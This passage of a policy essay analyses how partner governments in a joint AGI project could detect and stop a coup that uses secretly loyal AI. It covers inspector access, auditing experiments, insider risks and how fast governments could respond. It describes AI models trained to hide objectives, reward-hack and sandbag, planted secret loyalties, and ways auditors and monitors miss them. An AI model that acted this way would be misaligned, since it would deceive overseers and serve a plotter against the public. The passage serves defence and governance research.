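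The plotter also has to trust the loyal AI. Filan argued that a plotter who can make an AI hide its loyalty from auditors should worry that it is hiding other aims from the plotter too. Davidson was less hopeful, because the company might have better private tests than the auditors and might have been willing to deploy the AI anyway. But Davidson agreed that a company with such doubts might hesitate to rush its AI into the armed forces, which would give investigators more time.

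Deterrence would weaken if events moved quickly. With the same 20% annual chance of exposure, a plotter who needed to keep the secret for only six months would face about an 11% risk. Someone who had already planted a secret loyalty in an AI might also act sooner if they heard that a better test was coming. The deposit would do little to deter a president who was seizing power openly, because the president's AI might have no secret loyalty to find.

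## Insider access: what partner governments would need to see

Tripwires and deposited copies of a model help only if partner governments can see the evidence. Their formal power in MacAskill's design comes from votes, so each country would probably have an official on the project's board. Board members mostly see what managers show them. Suppose the Dutch member has to vote on deploying a new model and receives a report of the 400 safety tests it passed. The member cannot tell from the report whether the director's office has already been using the model for six months, or whether the model and the AI that tested it share a hidden loyalty. To find out, the Netherlands would need its own people inside the project.

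### Six levels of access

Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data. Ideally, auditors would also get the training code, the history of changes to it, and records of what researchers and research AIs did during development. They consider it essential to share sensitive information with employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, but would share it with allied countries, journalists and academics only "where possible". A joint project would have to give partner governments access closer to what those legislators would get.

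The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Access | What partners could catch | Risk factor it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and tests | A powerful model that the project has not announced | Exclusive access |
| Use of the model | Abilities missing from the reports, or open obedience to one leader | Exclusive access and singular loyalty |
| Logs of who runs what | A training run that nobody approved, or heavy use by one office | Exclusive access |
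| Training data and code | Material that teaches the model to favour one person | Singular and secret loyalty |
| Model weights | Internal signs of a hidden aim, or abilities that the model conceals | Secret loyalty |
| Power to approve changes | Any of these problems before it takes effect | All three |

Partners cannot rely on the reports alone, because the people under scrutiny write them. But the reports commit officials to specific claims. If a director signs a statement that no unannounced model exists and an inspector then finds one, the partners have a clear breach to act on.

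Using the model would give partner governments the same help that a plotter would have. If it can find a legal way to bypass Congress, it can also show partners how to block it. But the project might give partners a weaker version under the same name, or train the model to give their officials less help than it could.

Logs are useful only if they are complete. The project could copy them to a partner country as the computers write them, so that nobody could quietly edit them later. Davidson and colleagues point out that a court could demand a company's logs as evidence, so managers have an ordinary legal reason to keep fewer.

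Lamerton and Roger found that training data can reveal a loyalty that questioning misses. They had an AI monitor rate how worrying each conversation looked in random samples of 100 from their training data. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were ones that taught it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three highest-rated was. One suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, but they warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

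Partners with access to the weights could examine the model's internal activity or retrain a copy to see what it can really do. But under MacAskill's key-sharing plan, the United States and any three partners could block an inspection by refusing to decrypt the weights, so the treaty would need to give inspectors standing permission to work on decrypted weights at a sealed site.

Only the power to approve changes lets an inspector stop something as well as notice it. This power is also the easiest to weaken, because if AI researchers propose thousands of changes a day, a human who must approve each one will soon approve them all. Partners would do better to demand the right to approve only a few kinds of change, such as changes to whom the model obeys, which data it learns from and who may use it.

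### What auditors have found with different access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiment on this question. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated graders that score AI answers during training, then trained it not to admit this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

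The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The successful teams had its training data and weights. Later accounts differ on how many teams took part. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports three successes among four teams, while Davidson and colleagues report four successful teams with access to the training data. The count of three is more likely to be right, since Marks also co-wrote *AuditBench*.

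This is encouraging for partner governments that get deep access, and a warning to any that settle for only using the model. But the experiment involved one model and a handful of teams. The successful teams had both the data and the weights, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. No one had arranged the training data to mislead the teams, as a project director might.

Deep access was less successful in a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its collaborators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity. It caught one of the two models that were hiding something,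 missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single example of a correct answer restored the hidden ability in every model that was concealing one, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove deception.

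Partner governments could learn how capable a model is without being able to prove that anyone had tampered with it. False accusations also matter, because a partner that had wrongly accused the director of fraud three times would struggle to be taken seriously the fourth time. A plotter could deliberately provoke such mistakes.

In the largest comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties, and gave an AI investigator different tools to find the behaviours. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which generated many varied fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall, and one cut the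 success rate to 22.3%.

The investigator was a fairly small AI model, and it often made poor use of the evidence its tools produced. It also had no access to training data, so the results do not contradict those of Marks and colleagues. But they suggest that a partner government could receive the weights and learn little from them. New Zealand would need specialists who knew what to look for, and AI good enough to help them. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that the project share its best AI for AI research with auditors.

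### Why access should not depend on having a job

In a conventional research project, partners could get much of this access just by having their citizens work there. An engineer from Seoul who prepares training data every day could notice something strange in it without being a formal inspector. If that work were automated, partners would lose this access even if no one expelled their citizens.

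Suppose the project employs 4,000 researchers, 400 of them from partner countries, then automates most of the work and keeps only 100 people. If it cuts every group equally, ten partner researchers will remain to cover data, code, training, testing and security at every site. If managers favour people with the highest American security clearance, there may be none. The director could make these cuts for sound business reasons and realise only later how few people were left to monitor the project.

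Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. A joint project's treaty could list the posts that humans must fill. For example, it might require two inspectors chosen by partner governments at each stage, even if no other humans work there. If a post stayed vacant for more than a few days, work at that stage would stop, so the project could not get rid of an inspector by failing to replace one.

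The inspectors should work for their own governments, because the project could dismiss inspectors it employed. The host government could still cancel their visas or security clearances. Countries can similarly object to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the agency's board can step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. A joint project could let the United States reject a particular Canadian inspector on security grounds, but require it to accept a Canadian replacement within a week.

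Guaranteed posts would make the project slower and more expensive, and the inspectors would gradually understand less of the work. An inspector who has never trained a model by hand may not recognise an unusual way of doing it. Partners could keep their inspectors' skills up by having them train smaller models in a separate laboratory, but the project's managers would want to cut that cost too.

### The security cost of more insiders

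Every extra person with access might steal the model, sell its secrets or tamper with it. The British team that helped build the first atomic bomb included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed details of the design to the Soviet Union. British security had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that Fuchs was still in the British delegation that came to Washington in November 1947 to discuss which atomic secrets to declassify.

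An all-American staff would not have kept the bomb secret, because two Americans at Fuchs's laboratory, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. A director who wanted to exclude foreigners could still cite Fuchs with some justification.

A rough calculation shows that the number of insiders matters more for theft than for detection. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to steal the model, and a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a given act of tampering. With 20 insiders, the chance of a theft is about 2% a year, and the chance somebody reports the tampering is 64%. With 50 insiders, the figures are 5% and 92%. With 1,000, the chance of theft rises to 63%, while the chance of detection can improve only slightly.

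These figures are invented, and real inspectors would not be independent, since a forged record that fools one may well fool the others. But the figures suggest that partners should ask for a few dozen well-placed people with different kinds of expertise, who would help them much more than hundreds of people in ordinary jobs.

Inspectors from partner countries could also tamper with the AI, for example by planting a loyalty to their own prime minister. The project could reduce this risk by letting inspectors read the data and code and block a training run, but not change anything. They could still steal what they read. As a possible remedy, Davidson and colleagues mention having auditors question an AI that can see confidential material but cannot leak it, though in a joint project a plotter might control that AI.

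Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards inside the development process, such as separating duties. One team might write the rules for the model's behavior, another might write general software for turning such rules into training data, a third might use that software to produce the data, and a fourth might train the model. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty than someone who could influence every stage.

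They also want several people to review all the code used in development, though they acknowledge that two people could conspire to approve code that gives the AI a secret loyalty. A joint project has an advantage here because, if one reviewer answers to the Japanese government and another to the Canadian government, a plotter has to corrupt or deceive people whom no single leader can dismiss.

The remaining safeguard is to take a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights immediately after training and keep it in several safe places, which in a joint project could be the partners' capitals. This would detect an officer's tampering with the finished model, but not a loyalty that the director had built in during training. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so the partners would need to approve and record each update. Researchers also retrain models constantly for their experiments,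 and Davidson and colleagues admit that better defences against misuse of this process need research.

The partners could test these safeguards by asking a team to plant a harmless loyalty in a model, perhaps to a fictional senator, without warning the reviewers. If the loyalty reached the finished model unnoticed, the partners would know the safeguards did not work.

### What Britain could see under the Quebec Agreement

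Davidson and colleagues offer the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model. Under it, Britain had seats on a joint committee, a right of consent, and scientists inside the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

Roosevelt and Churchill approved the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It committed the United States and Britain never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving third parties information about it (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning. The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian, but Canada had no right of consent over use of the bomb.

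Access varied with the kind of work. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Scientists could exchange it with colleagues working on the same part of the research. The committee would approve arrangements case by case for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants.

About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and some did central work on it. The Americans largely kept British scientists away from Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State. Britain therefore learned a great deal about how a bomb worked but much less about how to run the plants that made its material.

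Britain used its right of consent on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of the bomb. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee took note. The entry includes no city, date or number of bombs. Britain was at war with Japan and wanted the same result as the United States, so the episode provides little evidence of whether a partner could have refused.

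### How Britain lost its right of consent

The right of consent formally lasted until 1948, but the historian Andrew Brown writes that the agreement's "sway did not survive the end of the war". The first dispute was about information. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the two leaders had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it. In November 1945, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation".

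When Britain asked for help in building plants to make plutonium, President Truman replied that the United States had promised help only with basic science. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to the results of the joint work. Hansard (1951) records a similar complaint in the House of Commons that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset". A joint AGI project could run into the same argument over a phrase like "full access", so its treaty would need to list the data, code, logs and sites that inspectors may see.

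Congress then restricted cooperation without knowing what the president had promised. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) barred exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working. Members of Congress first learned of Britain's right of consent on 12 May 1947, nine months after the act became law. Hewlett and Duncan report that Senators Hickenlooper and Vandenberg were shocked and outraged. A week earlier, Senator Connally had been astonished to learn that the British knew how to make the bomb.

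Secrecy made the Quebec Agreement fragile, because the legislators who could have defended it had no part in making it. But they might have rejected it if they had been asked to approve it. Senator Vandenberg told officials that he would not support any arrangement that required the United States to consult another country about using the bomb. A joint AGI project that needed the Senate's approval would be harder to undo than the Quebec Agreement, but also much harder to start.

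Britain still had leverage in 1947. It was receiving half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and American plants needed more of that ore to run at full capacity. But Britain also needed American money to recover from the war. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg's warning that he would seek conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed.

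In January 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent and much of its ore. The United States would take the Congo's entire output for two years, and Britain would reduce its stockpile. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas. Under Secretary of State Lovett told Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Two leaders had created the right of consent through an informal promise, and officials could end it almost as informally. They recorded the new terms as minutes of a committee meeting, so the Senate did not have to approve them.

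Attlee later tried to recover at least a right to be consulted. In December 1950, Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records Truman explaining that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. American officials soon maintained that Truman had corrected his statement about consulting Britain. The British kept the statement in their own minutes but deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans.

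British scientists kept their knowledge after their government lost its legal rights. The McMahon Act could stop new information from reaching Britain, but William Penney had already learned from his work at Los Alamos. He went on to lead the development of Britain's own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

Partners in an AGI project might keep less knowledge than the British physicists did. The physicists learned by doing the work themselves, but AI might do most of the work in a joint AGI project, and much of the resulting knowledge would be in model weights that the inspectors could not take home. For similar protection, partners would need their own chips and development teams, or working copies of the model.

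Nobody tried to seize power in Washington with the atomic bomb in these years, so the history cannot show whether British insiders would have noticed an attempt or whether their government would have resisted it. The agreement would have given the British little basis to object, because it covered use of the bomb against Britain and third parties but not a president's use of it to threaten opponents at home. A joint project that copied these clauses could require six governments to consent before anyone used AGI against a foreign country, but leave a president free to use it against Congress.

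## Speed: whether partner governments could act in time

Inspectors who find clear evidence of a plot still have to convince their ministers, and the ministers still have to agree on a response. The joint project can stop a seizure only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time from the first visible step to an irreversible advantage.

An advantage becomes irreversible when the partners can no longer do anything to remove it. Suppose a Japanese inspector discovers that the director's office has moved a third of the project's chips to a secret training run. The inspector takes four days to confirm it, the partner governments take three weeks to agree on a response, and technicians take a day to carry it out, for a total of 26 days. That leaves plenty of time if the new model will be able to take over the army's networks in two months, but it is too late if the model needs only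 two weeks, even though nobody on the partners' side made a mistake.

How long partner governments have to act depends on when they first detect signs of a plot, not on when it began. A secretly loyal model might be installed in army drones for three years before it receives its order, and partners who had noticed nothing would have only the hours between the drones' first move and the fall of the government. If an inspector found the hidden loyalty in the second year, the partners would have about a year, which is enough time for even slow governments to act.

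### Why the window could be short

A secret build-up of weapons could also be fast. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI from a single project could put much more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. They also expect each AI system to think far faster than a person, perhaps doing a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. At those speeds, one system would do 2.5 to 30 years' worth during a 30-day consultation, and the project might run millions of systems.

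AI might also improve much faster. If it made three years of progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, it would improve as much during a 30-day consultation as it used to in nine months, and the partners' latest test results would be badly out of date by the time they voted.

In the extreme case described in MacAskill's note on world government for Forethought, a project that built superintelligence might quickly raise its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed, unless others soon restrained it. The size of its advantage would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the fast progress lasted, and how far the project could go without outside suppliers. MacAskill does not think anyone knows these things, but thinks the evidence cannot rule out fast, long-lasting progress that needs no outside suppliers. Partners could delay the project by withholding chips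 if it needed new ones every month, but not if it needed only better software.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI was already improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the increase. This is still far from an intelligence explosion, since three years of progress in four months would be nine times the normal pace.

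Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial, and that it is much harder to see in public models alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. A partner government that relied on published information could therefore misjudge how much time it had.

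### Why it could be long

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations have always been slow to adopt new technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. An army would probably need years to test, buy and deploy robot soldiers, so partner governments could spend a month in talks and still have time to act.

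According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production also grows slowly, doubling about every three years, and it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gears for robot joints currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what the world makes now.

Even in forecasts of very rapid growth, industrial expansion takes years. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, and that fully automated robot factories could then double in number about once a year. Damon Binder reaches a similar doubling time in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using the US government's records of what each industry buys from the others. At one doubling a year, a plotter would need more than six years to go from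 one robot factory to a hundred.

But these forecasts concern whole economies, and a plotter may need only a small force. Sixty soldiers were enough in Dahomey. According to Epoch AI, factories already make about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Today's robots could not replace soldiers, but if better software ever made that possible, a plotter could use existing robots without building new factories.

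Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee any automated factory that could switch quickly and quietly to making weapons, whatever it makes now. Partners might have years to respond if they treated the opening of such a factory as the first visible step, but only weeks if they waited until it started making weapons.

A plotter could also skip much of what slows ordinary adoption, such as the need for high reliability. Someone with a thousand drones might accept that two hundred will crash, whereas a hospital cannot use a surgical robot that fails once in a hundred operations. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore good evidence that armies will take years to automate, but weak evidence that a seizure of power would be slow once they had.

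It would also help the partners if AI could not learn what it needed inside a laboratory, a possibility *Lab vs. Life* raises in discussing Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI that had to learn strategy by working in real ministries and armies would be much harder to hide than one that could learn it in a data centre.

Nobody can predict with much confidence how long partner governments would have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. They give the example of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, though his predictions about its social effects mostly did not. Partners would need to predict both how capable the AI will become and how quickly someone could use it to take over a government.

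### What a month's delay costs

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

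The tasks are mostly software work that a computer can check. A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and the AI still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Planning a coup probably depends more on judgement than writing software does, so the time horizon is at best a rough guide to how fast the danger grows.

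Still, the time horizon gives a sense of how far AI could advance during a delay. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* days. At METR's pace, *d* is about 110, so during a 30-day consultation the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(30/110), or about 1.2, from 27 hours to about 33. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the factor would be 2^(30/14), or about 4.4, and the horizon would reach 119 hours. Nobody has observed a doubling time anywhere near two weeks, but it illustrates what an intelligence explosion might do.

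| Length of delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes two weeks (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 86 times |

At today's pace of AI development, partners could spend a month on a decision without falling far behind, but at the hypothetical pace, the project would replace the model under discussion long before three months of talks ended.

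*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If METR's horizons were always too long by the same factor, the table would not change, because the starting and final figures would both shrink by that factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would mean that AI advances less during a given delay.

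The doubling time holds up well on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. Even a 10% change would leave the 30-day figure at about 1.2.

Delay would also do less harm if partner governments could use the same model as the plotter, because their AI advisers would improve as fast as the plotter's, although the ministers would still need time to meet.

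### How quickly governments and plotters move

Existing laws give AI companies days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These periods start when the company learns of the incident, and the reports go to officials in the United States. Partner governments would have to wait for those officials to tell them, and a plotter who ran the company might not report anything.

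Military coups have often been over within days. In Singh's account, the outcome can follow within hours once officers settle on a likely winner. Chile's armed forces moved early on 11 September 1973 and took the presidential palace that afternoon. In Egypt, the army gave President Morsi a public ultimatum on 1 July 2013 and removed him two days later. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A company that learned of a coup on its first day could meet California's 15-day reporting deadline and still report the coup more than a week after it had succeeded by that definition.

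The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody designed the laws to stop coups. Inspectors might also catch plotters during the weeks or months they spend preparing. But the comparison suggests that partners should not rely on a deadline of several days to stop the final stage of a coup. A treaty could require inspectors to alert every partner capital within an hour of finding certain kinds of evidence, and let a duty officer in each capital order a first response before ministers meet.

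Allied governments can agree quickly when the facts are clear. NATO members invoked their mutual defence clause on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. But NATO also needs every member's consent to admit a new country, and Sweden waited nearly two years after applying in May 2022 because Turkey and Hungary held out. Partner governments might respond within a day if soldiers occupied Congress, but they could easily take nearly two years to agree on disputed evidence of a secret loyalty, especially if one of them wanted something in return for its vote.

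### Whether the project stops or keeps running without a decision

MacAskill's design mostly lets the project keep running until the members agree to stop it. A plotter could therefore keep working while the partners argue, and could prolong the argument by questioning the evidence, asking for another technical review or persuading one undecided government to request another meeting.

The treaty could reverse this by applying an expiry rule to the whole project, not just to a country under review, so that nobody could run the most capable models unless the partners renewed permission. The plotter would then need the partners to reach a decision. With weekly renewals, the plotter could run the models for at most seven days of the same 30-day argument. The computers themselves would have to enforce the rule, for example through the keys that unlock the model, because otherwise a host government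 could ignore the deadline and keep running the models.

Weekly renewal would work best against slow preparations such as a secret training run. It would do little against a seizure that took two days, because the plotter could start the morning after a renewal. To stop that, partners would also need the power to order an immediate pause.

This rule would sometimes cause a shutdown by mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that the partners miss a renewal for an innocent reason, such as a change of government or a trade dispute. The chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If hospitals and banks depended on the project, its members would not tolerate this for long. The rule would do less damage if permission expired only for training new models, designing weapons and changing whom the AI obeys, while hospitals kept the models they already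 had.

Frequent renewal could also become a formality. An official who has approved weekly renewals for a year without incident will probably not read the next set of papers very carefully. A monthly vote after a proper inspection might protect the partners better than a weekly vote with no inspection.

Emergency pauses have similar drawbacks. Suppose each of eight partners could order a three-day pause twice a year, and each pause would end unless six founders extended it. Together, the partners could stop the project for up to 48 days a year without any extensions. A partner might use its pauses to bargain over something unrelated, and a rival power outside the project might bribe or blackmail one government into using them.

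The pressure to suspend the rule would be greatest during a war or a major cyberattack, when American commanders could argue that even a three-day pause might lose them the war. Partners that relied on American protection might well agree, much as fear of a surprise attack led Britain and the United States to keep the Thor warheads on their missiles. A plotter could exploit this by staging a cyberattack, as the leader does in Davidson and colleagues' executive coup scenario.

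The treaty could limit the damage by specifying in advance what an emergency permits. For example, the armed forces could keep using models that partners had already approved, but nobody could train new models or change the approved models' instructions. This would allow an adequate defence in most wars, but it would not help if one of the approved models already had a secret loyalty.

### When partners have years to act

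An executive coup is usually slow, as Venezuela's was after Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. AI could speed one up because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A president with millions of AI workers could investigate every opponent's taxes in a month. But elections and court cases would still run on their own schedules, so an executive coup in the United States would probably take years, giving partner governments time to meet dozens of times.

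Partner governments may fail to act in time because no single step toward dictatorship seems to justify a shutdown. Suppose they would accept ten shutdowns to prevent an American dictatorship. A president then takes ten steps, each of which raises the chance of dictatorship by three percentage points. Preventing any one step is worth only 0.3 of a shutdown, so partners who judge the steps one at a time never act. Together, the steps raise the chance by 30 percentage points, which would justify three shutdowns.

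Partners could avoid this mistake by comparing the country with how it was when they signed the treaty, rather than at the last meeting. For smaller steps, they could also prepare milder responses, such as delaying a shipment of chips or moving some of the project's computing power abroad. These would be easier to agree on than a shutdown and easier to reverse if the partners had misjudged the president.

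Even if partners have years to act, waiting could make their actions less effective. At the current pace measured by METR, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and the president's AI might improve greatly over the same period. The United States would also accumulate more chips. Delaying a shipment after the president's third step might therefore achieve more than a full shutdown after the tenth.

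## A joint project compared with a national project and with several developers

Whether a joint project would make a coup less likely depends on what it replaces. If the United States would otherwise build AGI in a single government project, bringing in eight allies adds people who can object. If several companies would otherwise compete to build it, a joint project would remove the checks that these rivals place on each other, and the allies might not make up for that loss.

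### Compared with a single American project

An American project with one director and strict secrecy could give eight allied governments votes, keys and inspectors while Congress and the courts kept their existing powers. A plotter would then face roughly the same obstacles as before if all the allies' safeguards failed, and more if any of them worked.

Involving allies could slightly weaken domestic oversight. Congress might pay less attention if it assumed that foreign inspectors were watching, and the director could withhold documents from a Senate committee because they contained Japanese or German secrets. The benefit of having inspectors whom the president cannot dismiss probably outweighs these drawbacks.

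In his design note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a joint project might also reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military uses of AI, because members who pool their resources might get further ahead of competitors than the United States would alone. This matters for coups because Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push armies into adopting autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards. But a larger lead would also make the project's AI more useful to a plotter, since fewer people outside the project could match it.

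### What disappears when rivals merge

Competing developers can make a coup harder without trying to. Suppose engineers at one company notice that a rival's model behaves oddly whenever someone mentions the rival's chief executive. They have the skill to investigate, comparable AI to help them and a commercial reason to publish what they find. If the two companies merged, these engineers would lose that commercial reason and would work for the same director as the people who built the model.

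Outside experts could not easily replace them, because if one project got far ahead, an auditor might have only older AI to work with and know to look only for older tricks.

The table lists what a merger would remove and how far partner governments could replace it.

| What competing developers provide | Could partner governments replace it? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders with the skill to expose tampering | Partly. They could hire specialists, who would depend on the project for current knowledge and the best AI. |
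| Independent AI that can audit or counterbalance the leading model | Only by training a comparable model separately, which would create a second developer. |
| A commercial reason to share new capabilities | Partly. The treaty could require sharing, but the governments could agree to change it. |
| Separate suppliers for the government and the armed forces | No. The partners' own forces might come to depend on the same supplier. |
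| Several executives whom a president must persuade or coerce | Yes. A president has less power over a foreign government than over an American company. |

Foreign partners would help most by making it harder for the president to form close ties with everyone leading the project. In their December 2024 note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson point out that a president has limited attention. With five companies, the administration can work closely with some and barely know the others. A single project would get all of that attention, and its leaders would probably become closely tied to the president. It would be much harder for the president to bring foreign governments into such a close relationship.

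Partner governments would be less reliable at spreading access to AI. Davidson and colleagues want all political parties, as well as foreign governments, to have AI that is good at political strategy. Nine governments might share this AI with each other but keep it from their own opposition parties. A company that wants customers has less reason to favour whoever is in office, although a large government contract could change that.

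### Two AIs that can check each other

In the AXRP interview, Davidson described the benefits of having a second developer. Two companies would train their AIs separately, using different software and methods, and each company's AI would audit the other's for secret loyalties. The army would then use both AIs. For instance, an OpenAI system might control a robot while an Anthropic system could shut it down. If someone at OpenAI had made the first system secretly loyal, the second probably would not share that loyalty and could still stop the robot.

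The risk depends heavily on how the army combines the two systems. Suppose each company has an independent 10% chance of supplying AI with an undetected secret loyalty. If every robot needs both systems to approve an action, the chance that both are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the army instead gives each company full control of half the robots, the chance that at least one half is compromised is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

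With a single supplier, the chance would be 10%. Adding a second company could therefore cut the risk to a tenth of that or nearly double it. Half the robots might well be enough for a coup, since Davidson thinks a tenth of them could be enough if the rest stayed out of the crisis. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several suppliers provide military AI and that they not all rely on AI from the same project. This advice works much better if the suppliers' systems can stop each other.

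The power to shut down the robots also creates a smaller danger. Someone who controlled the second company's AI could not make them attack, but could switch them off while a few loyal soldiers took the presidential palace. The army could reduce this danger by keeping human units that do not depend on either system.

The two AIs might also fail together, for example because both companies trained on the same data or used one company's model to write training material for the other's. Even without such a flaw, a president could order both companies to build openly obedient systems, and then neither system would shut the other down. Davidson told AXRP that even a few competing companies could be in a weak position to refuse such demands.

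A second developer is most useful against an executive who secretly builds a loyalty into one company's AI. Partner governments are most useful against a president who openly demands obedience from every company, provided that the treaty gives those governments a say over whom the AI obeys.

### How close the developers are now

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. They thought the number of leading developers would probably fall as costs rose. The cost of training a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold each year. But the computing power needed to match an existing model was falling to a third of its previous level each year, so less wealthy groups could often catch up within a year or two.

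The field has not narrowed yet. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that four developers were within five points of each other on scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

Moonshot also promised to release Kimi's weights to the public, which would make it an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that the best closed models have already reached. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found a similar lag, averaging four months since January 2026.

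The gap may be larger on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by about 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A coup plotter would also face unpublished problems, so the longer lag may be the better guide.

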